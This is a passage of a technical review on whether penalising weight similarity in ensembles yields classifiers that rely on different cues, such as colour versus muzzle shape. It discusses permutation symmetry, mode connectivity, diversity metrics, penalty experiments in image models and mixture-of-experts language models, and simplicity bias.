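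Suppose W₁ passes on (*c*, *m*) unchanged and W₂ passes on (*c*, −*m*). The diagonal entries of W₁ᵀW₂ are 1 and −1, so the trace is zero and the flattened matrices are at right angles. If a picture has a strong colour signal (*c* = 3) and a faint muzzle (*m* = 0.5), the outputs are (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.95. The agreement on colour and the disagreement on the muzzle would cancel on average only if *c* and *m* varied by equal amounts.

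Activation functions alone can restore overlap between the outputs of two layers. If two wide layers have unrelated random weights, their outputs for a given input are almost at right angles before ReLU. After ReLU, none of the outputs is negative, so the terms of their dot product can no longer cancel, and the cosine rises to about 1/π, or 0.32. This happens without the layers using the same cue, so a high overlap between hidden outputs is weak evidence that they do.

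Kim's experts had weights almost at right angles even without a penalty, but the outputs of the two experts chosen for the same input were much more similar, with a mean squared cosine of 0.57. Comparing outputs is more meaningful here than between separately trained networks, because the model adds the experts' outputs together, so their coordinates match. Kim suggests that the activation function, the normalisation that follows it and regularities in language all contribute to the similarity of the outputs, but did not test how much each contributes.

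### A small change in weights can change the decision

Classifiers with similar weights can also make different decisions. For the three-number pictures, the classifiers (0.51, 0, 0.49) and (0.49, 0, 0.51) both give a total of 1 for every training lion. But the first classifies the yellow-brown husky as a lion, with a total of 0.02, and the second classifies it as a husky, with a total of −0.02. They disagree on every single-coloured animal whose colour and muzzle conflict, although their weights are only 0.028 apart and their cosine is 0.999. The two colour classifiers w and v are fifty times further apart and agree on all of those animals.

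The usual penalty on weight similarity would push this close pair apart, even though the two networks already make the different decisions Armstrong was looking for. However, neither network would be a good candidate to offer a person, because each mixes the two cues almost equally and decides by a very small margin.

### How loosely weights and outputs are linked in trained networks

These examples show what is possible, but training might avoid such cases. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, looked at the relationship in real networks. They defined the distance between two functions by the average squared difference between their outputs over a set of inputs:

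‖f − g‖² ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|²

A few hundred inputs were usually enough to estimate this distance to within a few per cent.

Three copies of an image network were trained from different random starts on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. After each pass through the data, the weights and the network's outputs on a large batch of other photographs were saved. The weight vectors started far apart and moved further apart throughout training. The functions started out almost the same, since untrained networks give much the same answers on average. They changed in nearly the same way during the first part of training and diverged only later. All three networks fitted their training photographs perfectly and classified about half of the test photographs correctly.

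Benjamin and colleagues also compared distance in weight space with distance in function space at different moments in the training of a single network. The relationship changed during training, and the two were not consistently positively correlated. For most of training, larger weight changes from one pass to the next went with smaller changes in the function. As the weights moved further from their starting point, so did the function, but a given movement of the weights changed the function most early in training. The ratio of the two distances settled at about the time the test error stopped improving.

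This is good evidence that no fixed ratio relates weight distance to difference in outputs. It is weaker evidence about which cues the networks use, because the comparison photographs came from the same distribution as the training set. A colour classifier and a muzzle classifier would behave alike on such photographs, and the late separation in outputs could reflect either different cues or just different mistakes.

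### Matching the units of separate networks

Other researchers have tested how much of the distance between trained networks comes from the order of their units, usually by averaging the networks' weights. If two networks do nearly the same calculation, the networks on the straight line between their weight vectors should also work. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on that line exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two networks' losses. It is typically large for separately trained networks of ordinary size.

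Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the loss barrier between two sufficiently wide networks comes almost entirely from the order of their units, so suitably reordering one network would remove it. They could not search all the orderings, so they trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between them with the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of a single network. The two sets of barriers behaved similarly across widths, depths and datasets. Their proof covers only untrained networks with one wide hidden layer.

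Ainsworth and colleagues then found good orderings directly. One of their three methods reorders the second network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the first network's, the opposite of what the distance penalty does. After matching, the barrier between two ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 fell to zero when the networks were 32 times the standard width. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the barrier fell by 67 per cent. At the standard width the method did not remove the barrier, either because it missed the right ordering or because the networks differ in some other way.

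Matching the units before measuring the distance would slow training and only partly fix the penalty. Finding the best match is NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer, so no efficient exact method is known. The approximate method takes seconds to minutes, which is a lot to add to each of many thousands of training steps. Ainsworth and colleagues also mention other changes that leave the function unchanged, such as moving features from one layer to another. The classifiers that read the left and right patches would still count as different after any matching.

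Later work has made the conjecture look less like a statement that all trained networks are shuffled copies of one another. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that even after matching, the activity of paired units typically has a correlation of only about 0.4. When two such units are averaged, the variance of the result is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7

times that of the originals. This 30 per cent loss seems to build up from layer to layer, until the last layers of a deep averaged network hardly respond to the picture at all. Rescaling the units to restore their variance reduced the barrier between two matched ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet by 74 per cent. So matching the units had hidden some real compatibility between the networks, but a correlation of 0.4 also leaves plenty of room for them to compute different things.

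The evidence also mostly concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that an ordering of neurons that aligns a network with one other network may not align it with the rest. Its experiments with three networks gave a first indication that a common ordering may exist when the networks are wide. For two-layer networks, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* shows theoretically that the barrier left after matching falls, rises and then falls again as width increases, a pattern called "double descent".

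Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) made a more serious correction in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*. They widened networks by a factor of 16 or 32 and averaged the weights of separately trained pairs without matching any units. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the averaged network lost between 0.5 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. When they matched the units by their weights before averaging, the loss disappeared in one case and grew in the other three, to as much as 7 points, though results varied a good deal between runs. Shuffling the units at random before averaging also did little harm.

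Ito and colleagues argue that the averaged network acts as an ensemble. In each layer, its output is roughly proportional to the sum of the two original networks' outputs. This requires each network to use only a few of the directions available in a wide layer, so that the two calculations interfere little with each other. When the researchers weakened the weight decay, the trained weights used more directions and the effect disappeared.

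If that explanation is right, a low barrier doesn't show that two networks are doing the same thing, and may only show that two different calculations can share the same set of weights. All these results also come from networks trained in the ordinary way. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can join without a barrier. A penalty that pushes members apart might lead to such solutions more often than ordinary training.

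Barriers are measured by the loss on familiar data, where every cue gives the right answer. The colour classifier (1, 0, 0) and the muzzle classifier (0, 0, 1) have no barrier between them. Their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), classifies every training picture correctly, but it gives the yellow-brown husky a total of zero.

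## What happened when weight penalties were tried?

Researchers have tried weight penalties on three kinds of member: whole classifiers, final layers that share one frozen network, and experts inside a single language model. Only the whole classifiers match Armstrong's proposal. In most of these experiments, the penalty had little effect on the members' outputs. But some were weak tests, because the weights were already almost at right angles or the penalty failed to separate them.

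### Measuring a difference in behaviour

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two members choose different classes. It doesn't account for confidence, so members that give "lion" probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent count as disagreeing, while members that give it 90 and 60 per cent count as agreeing.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) uses all the class probabilities. Let pₖ(c) be the probability that member k gives to class c, and p̄(c) the average over all K members. For one input,

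JSD = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_c pₖ(c) ln[pₖ(c) / p̄(c)]

The result is zero when the members give identical probabilities, even if they are all unsure. For five members, the maximum is ln 5, or about 1.61, when each is certain of a different class.

Prediction variance is the average squared gap between a member's probability and the members' average. With C classes,

V = (1/KC) Σₖ Σ_c [pₖ(c) − p̄(c)]²

The next table applies the three measures to two members and two classes.

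| "Lion", first member | "Lion", second member | Disagree? | JSD | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | no | 0.063 | 0.0225 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | yes | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | yes | 0.37 | 0.16 |

All three depend on the choice of inputs. Two classifiers that label every photograph in a set correctly never disagree on that set, whatever cues they use. Most experimenters therefore also test on corrupted photographs or on pictures of unfamiliar things. These inputs can show that members differ, but they don't show which cue each member uses, because they don't combine the colour of one class with the shape of another.

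Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares hidden layers instead of answers. A program runs the same inputs through two networks and records the hidden outputs in two tables, A and B, with one row per input. It subtracts the mean from each column and computes

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale. A value of 0 means that there is no linear relation between them.

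Rotating a layer's outputs doesn't change CKA, so CKA can detect a similarity that a dot product misses. It is exactly 1 for the two colour classifiers whose hidden layers output (*c*, *m*) and (*m*, −*c*). Gillis and Spadon describe CKA as unaffected by any invertible linear change, which is too broad. If *c* and *m* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, multiplying *m* by ten in one layer lowers the CKA to about 0.71, even though the next layer could undo this by dividing by ten.

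CKA can also miss a real difference. Two networks with the same hidden outputs (*c*, *m*) have a CKA of 1 even if one's output layer uses only colour and the other's uses only the muzzle. CKA does not always predict how useful a second network will be, either. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), combining a fine-tuned network with a perturbed version of it generally helped more when a CKA-based distance between them was larger. Vision transformers, a type of image network, did not follow this pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

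### Whole classifiers

In 2022 Mehrtens and colleagues tested WeightCos, the log-determinant penalty, as a baseline for penalties on the members' outputs, to contrast distance between weights with difference in function. Each ensemble had five members based on ResNet-20, and the researchers trained each kind of ensemble three times. In one design the members were separate networks, while in another, called TreeNet, they shared their early layers and then branched. The researchers tested both designs on ordinary photographs and on heavily corrupted ones.

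| Ensemble | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, WeightCos | Corrupted, no penalty | Corrupted, WeightCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.936 | 0.935 | 0.543 | 0.537 |
| Separate networks, CIFAR-100 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.300 | 0.303 |
| TreeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.523 | 0.517 |
| TreeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.710 | 0.705 | 0.288 | 0.283 |

The differences on CIFAR-10 are no larger than the spread between repeated runs, and those on CIFAR-100 are at most half a percentage point. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the published results for WeightCos cover only BatchEnsemble, a design whose members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble was also the exception to the general result, since WeightCos made its confidence more realistic. (Without such a penalty, its members were nearly identical in both weights and predictions when *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*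 (2026) compared them on handwritten digits.)

Members can behave differently without changing the ensemble's accuracy, so Mehrtens and colleagues also compared the members' predictions in the CIFAR-10 TreeNet. With WeightCos, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them was very low, and the members' top answers differed no more often than without the penalty. For each photograph, they also measured the lowest loss achieved by any member. An ensemble of varied specialists should score low on this measure, because one of them will usually be right. The ensembles with WeightCos and with no penalty had the highest scores of those tested.

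The same researchers also applied the log-determinant formula to the members' outputs on images of random noise. This raised the accuracy of the separate networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.543 to 0.579, so the formula itself did not cause the weight penalty's poor result.

WeightCos may have had little similarity to remove in the ensembles of separate networks, because their weight vectors would have been almost at right angles from the start. That would leave lengthening the vectors as the main way to improve the score. The experiment is good evidence that adding this penalty to an ordinary ensemble achieves nothing useful, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a penalty forced a large change in weights that began close together.

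D'Angelo and Fortuin made a more direct comparison in 2021, applying kernel repulsion to the members' weights in one set of ensembles and to their outputs in another, with three ways of estimating the repulsion for each. They trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits for the FashionMNIST ensembles and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 ones.

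They measured disagreement with a quantity close to the prediction variance, and reported its average on unfamiliar inputs divided by its average on ordinary test photographs. A high ratio means the members differ mainly on inputs that the training data don't cover well. The ranges in the table cover the three ways of estimating the repulsion.

| Ensemble | Clothing accuracy (%) | Clothing ratio | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ratio |
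|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.12 | 6.39 | 85.55 | 1.67 |
| Repulsion between weights | 91.20–91.31 | 6.36–6.61 | 85.64–85.90 | 1.63–1.66 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 91.19–91.26 | 6.89–6.95 | 84.76–84.89 | 1.72–1.75 |

Repulsion between weights left the ratio about the same, except for a small rise with one estimator on the clothing dataset. Repulsion between outputs raised the ratio on both datasets but lowered accuracy somewhat on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures for both kinds of repulsion do not support the original caption's claim that every version had better accuracy and diversity than an ordinary ensemble. An ensemble without repulsion, whose members trained with different settings, reached a ratio of 7.06 on the clothing dataset, higher than any repulsive ensemble.

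A ratio can also rise because the members agree more on familiar photographs, so it doesn't measure total disagreement. More disagreement did not always make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. With repulsion between outputs, the members' disagreement became more useful for detecting house numbers, but the uncertainty of their average prediction became less useful.

D'Angelo and Fortuin also ran a small experiment closer to the lion and husky problem. They fitted ensembles to points on a curve, with two clusters of training points and an empty gap between them. Many curves pass through both clusters and take different paths across the gap. Ordinary ensembles and those with repulsion between weights failed to represent this uncertainty properly. Repulsion between outputs, however, produced a range of curves close to that of a reference method that needs much more computation. In a similar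 test with two-dimensional points in different classes, the members with repulsion between weights all seemed to end up as the same classifier.

### Final layers on one frozen network

A weight penalty has more similarity to remove when members start with similar weights or when training brings their weights together. One example is the 32 linear heads of Gillis and Spadon, which ended up nearly parallel without a penalty. The heads classified the first five classes of CIFAR-10. The other five classes served as similar but unfamiliar inputs, and house numbers as very different unfamiliar inputs. Each result is an average over ten runs.

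On a small image network, the squared-cosine penalty separated the heads' weights, raising weight diversity (one minus the average absolute cosine between heads) from 0.037 to 0.981.

The heads' predictions still differed very little. In a separate comparison with ten members each, the penalised heads had a prediction variance of 0.054 × 10⁻³, while full networks trained separately without a penalty had a variance of 22.1 × 10⁻³, about 400 times as much. These variances correspond to standard deviations in class probability of about 0.7 percentage points for the heads and 15 for the full networks. The comparison didn't include heads trained without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the heads' small variance came from the penalty.

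The heads could also satisfy the penalty without changing any prediction. Each head turns 256 features into scores for five classes, and only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities. Adding the same vector to the weights for all five classes therefore has no effect on the predictions. Tran and colleagues described a similar shift for the gates of mixture-of-experts models. Suppose 32 identical heads each add a different vector of this kind, with all the added vectors at right angles to one another. If this makes each head's full weight vector about seven times as long, the cosine between any two heads falls to about 1/7², or 0.02, while their predictions remain identical on every possible photograph. It is unknown whether this happened during training.

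Small differences between members can still be useful for noticing unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Spadon scored each photograph by how much the heads disagreed, using a standard measure equivalent to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They then calculated the probability that a random unfamiliar photograph scores above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability depends only on the order of the scores, so even tiny disagreements can help if they are larger on unfamiliar photographs.

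| Frozen network | Weight diversity | Detection, similar inputs | Detection, very different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.037 → 0.981 | 0.646 → 0.656 | 0.697 → 0.685 |
| WRN-10-4, a stronger network | 0.038 → 0.970 | 0.746 → 0.771 | 0.845 → 0.869 |
| ResNet-18, tested on other datasets | 0.273 → 0.991 | 0.812 → 0.843 | 0.858 → 0.892 |

The gains on the two stronger networks are only 0.02 or 0.03, and on the small network the penalty slightly worsened the detection of house numbers. On a frozen text network, detection of documents with shuffled words rose from 0.825 to 0.881. Several heads may not be worth having for this purpose, because on ResNet-18 the original classifier's confidence detected unfamiliar inputs better than the penalised heads did, scoring 0.859 and 0.909.

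#### The same penalty one layer earlier

The penalty stopped working when each head had a hidden layer. Gillis and Spadon trained 32 two-layer heads to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and penalised the similarity of the weights leading into the hidden layers. The hidden layers' diversity, measured as 1 − CKA, was 0.015 both with and without the penalty. Prediction variance was 0.117 × 10⁻³ with the penalty and 0.124 × 10⁻³ without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Detection of the digits 5 to 9 barely changed, from 0.888 to 0.887. Training the shared network together with the heads gave the same result.

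They attribute this to the output layer, which can undo any rearrangement the penalty causes in the hidden layer. The two-layer heads are therefore a better guide to Armstrong's proposal than the linear heads, because ordinary classifiers have many layers above most of their weights.

For comparison, they penalised the hidden layers' outputs on actual inputs. For each batch, a program places the D hidden outputs of all K heads side by side in a table Z, with one row for each of the N inputs, and subtracts the column means. The penalty is

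Ω = (1/KD) ‖(1/N) ZᵀZ − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This pushes each hidden output towards a variance of 1 and towards zero covariance with every other hidden output, whether in the same head or another. Unlike the weight penalty, it changes when the inputs change.

On the digits, this covariance penalty raised the hidden layers' diversity from 0.015 to 0.520 and increased the prediction variance about sixfold. Detection of unfamiliar digits rose from 0.888 to 0.944, and accuracy stayed at 0.998. On ResNet-18, the covariance penalty scored 0.858 on similar inputs and 0.912 on very different ones, compared with 0.843 and 0.892 for the weight penalty. Two-layer heads with no penalty reached only 0.725 and 0.758, so the advantage did not come from having two layers.

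More diversity did not reliably improve detection. On the small image network, the covariance penalty gave ten heads a prediction variance of 9.27 × 10⁻³, about 170 times that of heads with the weight penalty. Yet its detection scores were worse, at 0.591 against the weight penalty's 0.644 for similar inputs and 0.605 against 0.679 for house numbers. Gillis and Spadon conclude that extra diversity improves detection only when the frozen network's features are good. The covariance penalty also did worse than the weight penalty on the text network when the unfamiliar documents were similar to the familiar ones.

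The covariance penalty had an optimal strength too, with detection on ResNet-18 best at a λ of about 0.5. At λ = 4, detection fell to 0.765 and 0.833, although the hidden layers' diversity was still rising. The heads' confidence also became a much poorer guide to their accuracy. This optimum does not apply to the squared-cosine penalty, which used λ = 3 throughout.

### Experts inside a language model

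Kim tested the squared-cosine penalty in January 2026 on a language model with about 130 million parameters. Each of its six mixture-of-experts layers had eight experts, and the gate chose two of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Unlike a classifier in Armstrong's sense, an expert receives only some of the text, and the model combines its output with that of another expert. Experts can therefore divide a task in ways that separate classifiers cannot.

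The penalty applied to one weight matrix in each expert. Overlap in the table is the mean squared cosine either between the experts' weights or between the outputs of the two chosen experts.

| Penalty strength λ | Mean weight overlap | Mean output overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

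The output overlap stayed close to 0.57. The weight overlap, which the penalty was supposed to reduce, rose to five times its original value.

That rise should not happen if training finds the lowest joint loss. Let L be the language loss and S the weight overlap. Suppose the best weights are *a* at strength λ₁ and *b* at a greater strength λ₂. Since each set of weights is the best at its own strength,

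L(*a*) + λ₁S(*a*) ≤ L(*b*) + λ₁S(*b*)

L(*b*) + λ₂S(*b*) ≤ L(*a*) + λ₂S(*a*)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives

(λ₂ − λ₁)[S(*b*) − S(*a*)] ≤ 0

so a stronger penalty can never increase the overlap. Real training does not find the exact minimum, and this model trained for only 10,000 steps, so the argument doesn't make Kim's result impossible. It does mean that the result needs an explanation.

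The penalty seems too small to raise the overlap by 39 per cent. Eight experts form 28 pairs, so with an average overlap of 0.00054 and λ = 0.001, the penalty adds about 0.000015 per layer to a language loss of roughly 1.8. Chance differences between runs might explain one such rise, and the table of overlaps gives no spread between runs. But the overlap is higher at each successive penalty strength, which looks more systematic. Kim suggests that the penalty interferes with the natural course of training, but does not identify how. A programming error is also possible.

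Whatever the cause, the experiment does not show what happens when a penalty succeeds in separating the experts' weights. The weights were nearly perpendicular in every run. Their typical cosine rose from about 0.023 to 0.053, so the angle between them fell from 88.7 to 87.0 degrees. The outputs hardly responded to this change of less than two degrees, but we can't infer much from that about how they would respond to a large one.

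Kim also calculated the correlation between weight overlap and output overlap across seven penalty strengths. It was −0.293 (p = 0.523), which Kim takes as confirmation that the two are independent. Seven points are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the 95 per cent confidence interval here runs from −0.857 to 0.590. The data are therefore compatible with a strong negative relationship, a fairly strong positive one, or none.

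The better evidence is that the experts' outputs were not close to perpendicular, even though their weights were. This evidence is still limited because the comparison includes only the experts that the gate selected for each token, and the gate may tend to select two that respond similarly.

*Function Over Form* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, on a language model with 4.8 billion parameters and 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. He, Liu and colleagues credit an orthogonality penalty, one of their baselines, with promoting diversity among the experts. This only appears to contradict the findings above, because the penalty acts on the gate's weights, a vector for each expert. Pushing these vectors apart changes how the model distributes text among the experts, and affects the experts' own weights only indirectly, through the text they learn from.

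He and colleagues ran the same tokens through all the experts and measured the experts' similarity as the square root of the usual CKA. In the fourth layer, the average similarity was 0.084 with the orthogonality penalty and 0.263 with a method that balances the experts' workloads by adjusting the gate's scores. Another balancing method, which adds a term to the loss, reached 0.089 without the orthogonality penalty. In the eighth layer, this second method gave a lower similarity than the orthogonality penalty, at 0.077 against 0.084. How much the penalty appears to help therefore depends largely on which balancing method it is compared with.

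The penalty also left the workloads very uneven, with some experts receiving far more tokens than others. Of the six training methods compared at this size, it gave the highest language loss, though by a tiny margin, and the lowest score on three of six benchmarks. He and colleagues attribute these results to the uneven workloads, which they say kept the model from making full use of its experts.

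Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, found only limited gains from the same kind of gate penalty in a model with three billion parameters. The gate vectors in their ordinary model were already nearly at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.15. They also argue that having gate vectors at right angles is only weakly connected to having specialised experts, because ordinary training doesn't closely tie a gate vector to what its expert can do. Even if all the gate vectors and all the experts' weights were at right angles, a gate vector could still send tokens to an expert poorly suited to them.

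## Why might separated networks still choose colour?

Ordinary training moves each network towards the simplest cue that fits the labels. If that cue is colour, both networks in a pair can end up using it despite the weight penalty, because the penalty does not favour shape over colour.

### How researchers measure simplicity bias

Calling colour simpler than shape requires a definition of "simple". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) counts the fewest straight pieces needed to form a boundary between two classes, and treats a cue that needs fewer pieces as simpler. Suppose one number describing each picture is always positive for lions and negative for huskies, so a single cut separates the classes. A second number falls into five bands that alternate between husky and lion, so separating the classes takes four cuts. Both numbers predict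 the label perfectly, but the first is simpler.

To find out which cue a network used, the researchers scrambled one cue at a time, replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example picked at random and leaving everything else unchanged. In a two-class task, a network that depends entirely on the scrambled cue drops to 50 per cent accuracy, while a network that ignores it gives the same answers as before.

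The networks used only the simple cue, even when the data also contained 249 complex cues. Similar networks learned the complex cues perfectly once the simple cue was removed, so those cues weren't too hard to learn. In another test, the simple cue was noisy and allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100 per cent. The networks still relied on the noisy cue and scored about 95 per cent.

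The bias was just as strong with pictures. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures classified them by the digit alone. Replacing the vehicle with a random one had no effect, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes. Ensembles of independently trained networks still did not use the complex cues.

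These experiments only work if the researcher knows the cues in advance. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues defined the bias without this requirement. A network shows the bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs, and a separate network trained on inputs with those directions removed is still accurate. They found this pattern in networks trained on real photographs, including a set of landbirds and waterbirds. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an extremely wide network with one hidden layer learns to use a single linear cue and none of the more complex ones.

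### Where the bias weakens

Much of this evidence comes from stochastic gradient descent, the most basic optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam, a very common alternative, is more resistant to the bias. On synthetic clusters of points, gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible.

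Muon, a newer optimiser, can learn several features at once. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), it learned a digit and a misleading pixel at the same time. This helped when the pixel was bright, but gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that training on small batches makes Muon learn features one after another, which restores a simplicity bias.

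Changing the optimiser is unlikely to be enough for Armstrong's purpose. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports training small networks on the digit and vehicle pictures with Adam and with Muon. Under ordinary training, the networks did not use the vehicles with either optimiser. A network that learned both cues would still be a single mixed classifier, whereas Armstrong wanted separate candidates.

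More data can also lead a network to use a more complex cue. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain this by adding the bits needed to write down a rule to the bits needed to describe the labels given that rule. Suppose a shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than a colour rule, but saves 0.1 bits per photograph on the labels. Beyond 10,000 photographs, the shape rule needs fewer bits in total. If colour and shape are completely correlated, however, the shape rule saves nothing on the labels, so the theory would predict no switch.

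The cause of the bias is less settled than its existence. One explanation is that training favours a wide margin, the gap a classifier leaves between the classes. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the preference for shortcuts remained when they controlled the margin, so the margin can't be the only major cause. They studied data in which a shortcut dominates most examples, which is not quite the same as complete correlation.

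There is also some doubt about which cue networks favour in real photographs. Earlier researchers claimed that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested this by suppressing one kind of feature at a time, and found that the networks relied mostly on local shape. Reliance on colour and texture varied with the type of image. In tasks that depend on texture, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks used a few coarse patterns even though fine detail predicted the labels better. Armstrong's guess that a lion-husky classifier would use colour is plausible, but one would have to test the trained network to be sure.

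### A cue test with four parts

A cue test keeps one cue intact and randomises the others or makes them conflict with it. Teney and colleagues built one from collages of four image blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block shows one of two chosen classes. In training, all four blocks match the label. In each of the four test sets, only one block still predicts the label, and the other three are random. A network that uses only the digit should score nearly 100 per cent on the digit test and about 50 per cent on the other three.

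They trained 32 small networks from different random starts, then did the same with several ordinary regularisers, which are additions to training meant to improve performance on new data. They repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of the 32 networks on each test. In the top row, only the tested block predicted the labels during training, so this row shows how well this kind of network can learn each block.

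| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block predictive | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Different random starts | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Dropout | 98.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Three other regularisers | 98.8–99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |

Teney and colleagues report that every network used only the digit and never scored above chance on the other blocks. The figures support this except for dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. The best networks trained with dropout reached 53 to 55 per cent, so a few may have made slight use of another block. They still scored far below the accuracy that the top row shows is possible for house numbers and clothing.

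The five repeats without a regulariser produced 160 networks, none of which learned to rely on a harder block. If we treat the runs as independent, the true share of runs that would do so is probably below 2 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Training a few more networks from random starts is therefore a poor way to find the other cues. Networks can learn these cues, since a penalty on how the classifiers respond to their inputs produced networks that used each of the four blocks.

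### How much room colour solutions take up

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested colour and shape directly. They used pictures of a triangle, square or ellipse on a black background. In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels. They then tested the networks on every combination of the cues and scored the answers once for each cue, as if that cue determined the right label. A network that used only colour would score 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent for each of the other cues.

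Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network from ten random starts each, and all three scored close to 100 per cent for colour. Two of them used practically nothing else, while ResNet-20 also used size, shape and orientation a little. ResNet-20 and one of the others were trained with Adam, so Adam did not prevent the preference here either. When colour was left out of the set of agreeing cues, the networks preferred size. On photographs of faces no cue was as dominant, but the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

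They then trained networks to use a single cue, such as shape, by training them on all the combinations with that cue as the label. They shifted each network's weights by a random amount and retrained it on the ambiguous pictures. The colour networks returned to using colour even after large shifts, while the shape, size and orientation networks increasingly turned into colour classifiers as the shifts grew.

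In another test, they joined a colour network to an orientation network by a curved path through weight space. Every network on this path had almost zero loss on the ambiguous pictures. Colour was the dominant cue along most of the path, and orientation was dominant only near the orientation network.

Scimeca and colleagues explain these results by how complex each cue is. The smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels had about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theoretical work suggests that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, so colour solutions should be far more common.

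None of this measures volume directly, and comparing widths is a poor substitute. If the colour and shape regions were balls in ResNet-20's weight space, which has roughly 270,000 dimensions, a colour ball with a radius 1 per cent larger than the shape ball's would have about 10^1167 times its volume. The real regions are not balls, but the example shows how sensitive volume is to small differences in width. The widths also don't fully match the preferences of ordinary training, which favoured size over shape even though shape networks withstood larger shifts.

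### From abundant colour solutions to two colour classifiers

If colour solutions fill most of the region where the loss is low, two networks can move far apart without leaving that region, and both remain colour classifiers. Parts of this argument rest on experiments and parts on inference:

1. Colour classifiers can have very different weights. This is certain, since reparametrisation alone can produce them.
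2. Training reaches the simplest cue from many random starts. Scimeca and colleagues showed this for coloured shapes, and Teney and colleagues for collages. Neither group reports the angles between the trained networks' weights, but Fort and colleagues found such angles to be close to 90 degrees in ordinary image networks.
3. Colour solutions take up most of the low-loss region. This is an inference from the shifts and the paths.
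4. Members trained with a weight penalty stay among the colour solutions. This is also an inference, because these experiments had no such penalty. A penalty might push networks into parts of weight space where other cues are more common.

The penalty can fail even if colour classifiers fill only a modest share of the region, because two of them can still satisfy it. Their share affects how likely training is to find such a pair instead of one colour classifier and one shape classifier.

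A distance penalty might even favour colour. Scimeca and colleagues found that the loss rises more gently around colour solutions than around orientation solutions. Suppose the loss rises by ½*hr*² when the weights move a distance *r*, where *h* is the curvature, and the penalty rewards the move by λ*r*. The joint loss is lowest at

*r* = λ/*h*

and the net gain there is λ²/2*h*. Halving the curvature doubles both the distance and the gain, so a flatter region offers more separation at a better price. This is a guess about trained networks, however. Scimeca and colleagues compared the loss only along randomly chosen directions, and rescaling a network's hidden units can change how flat its surroundings look.

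### Do ordinary ensembles already contain the alternatives?

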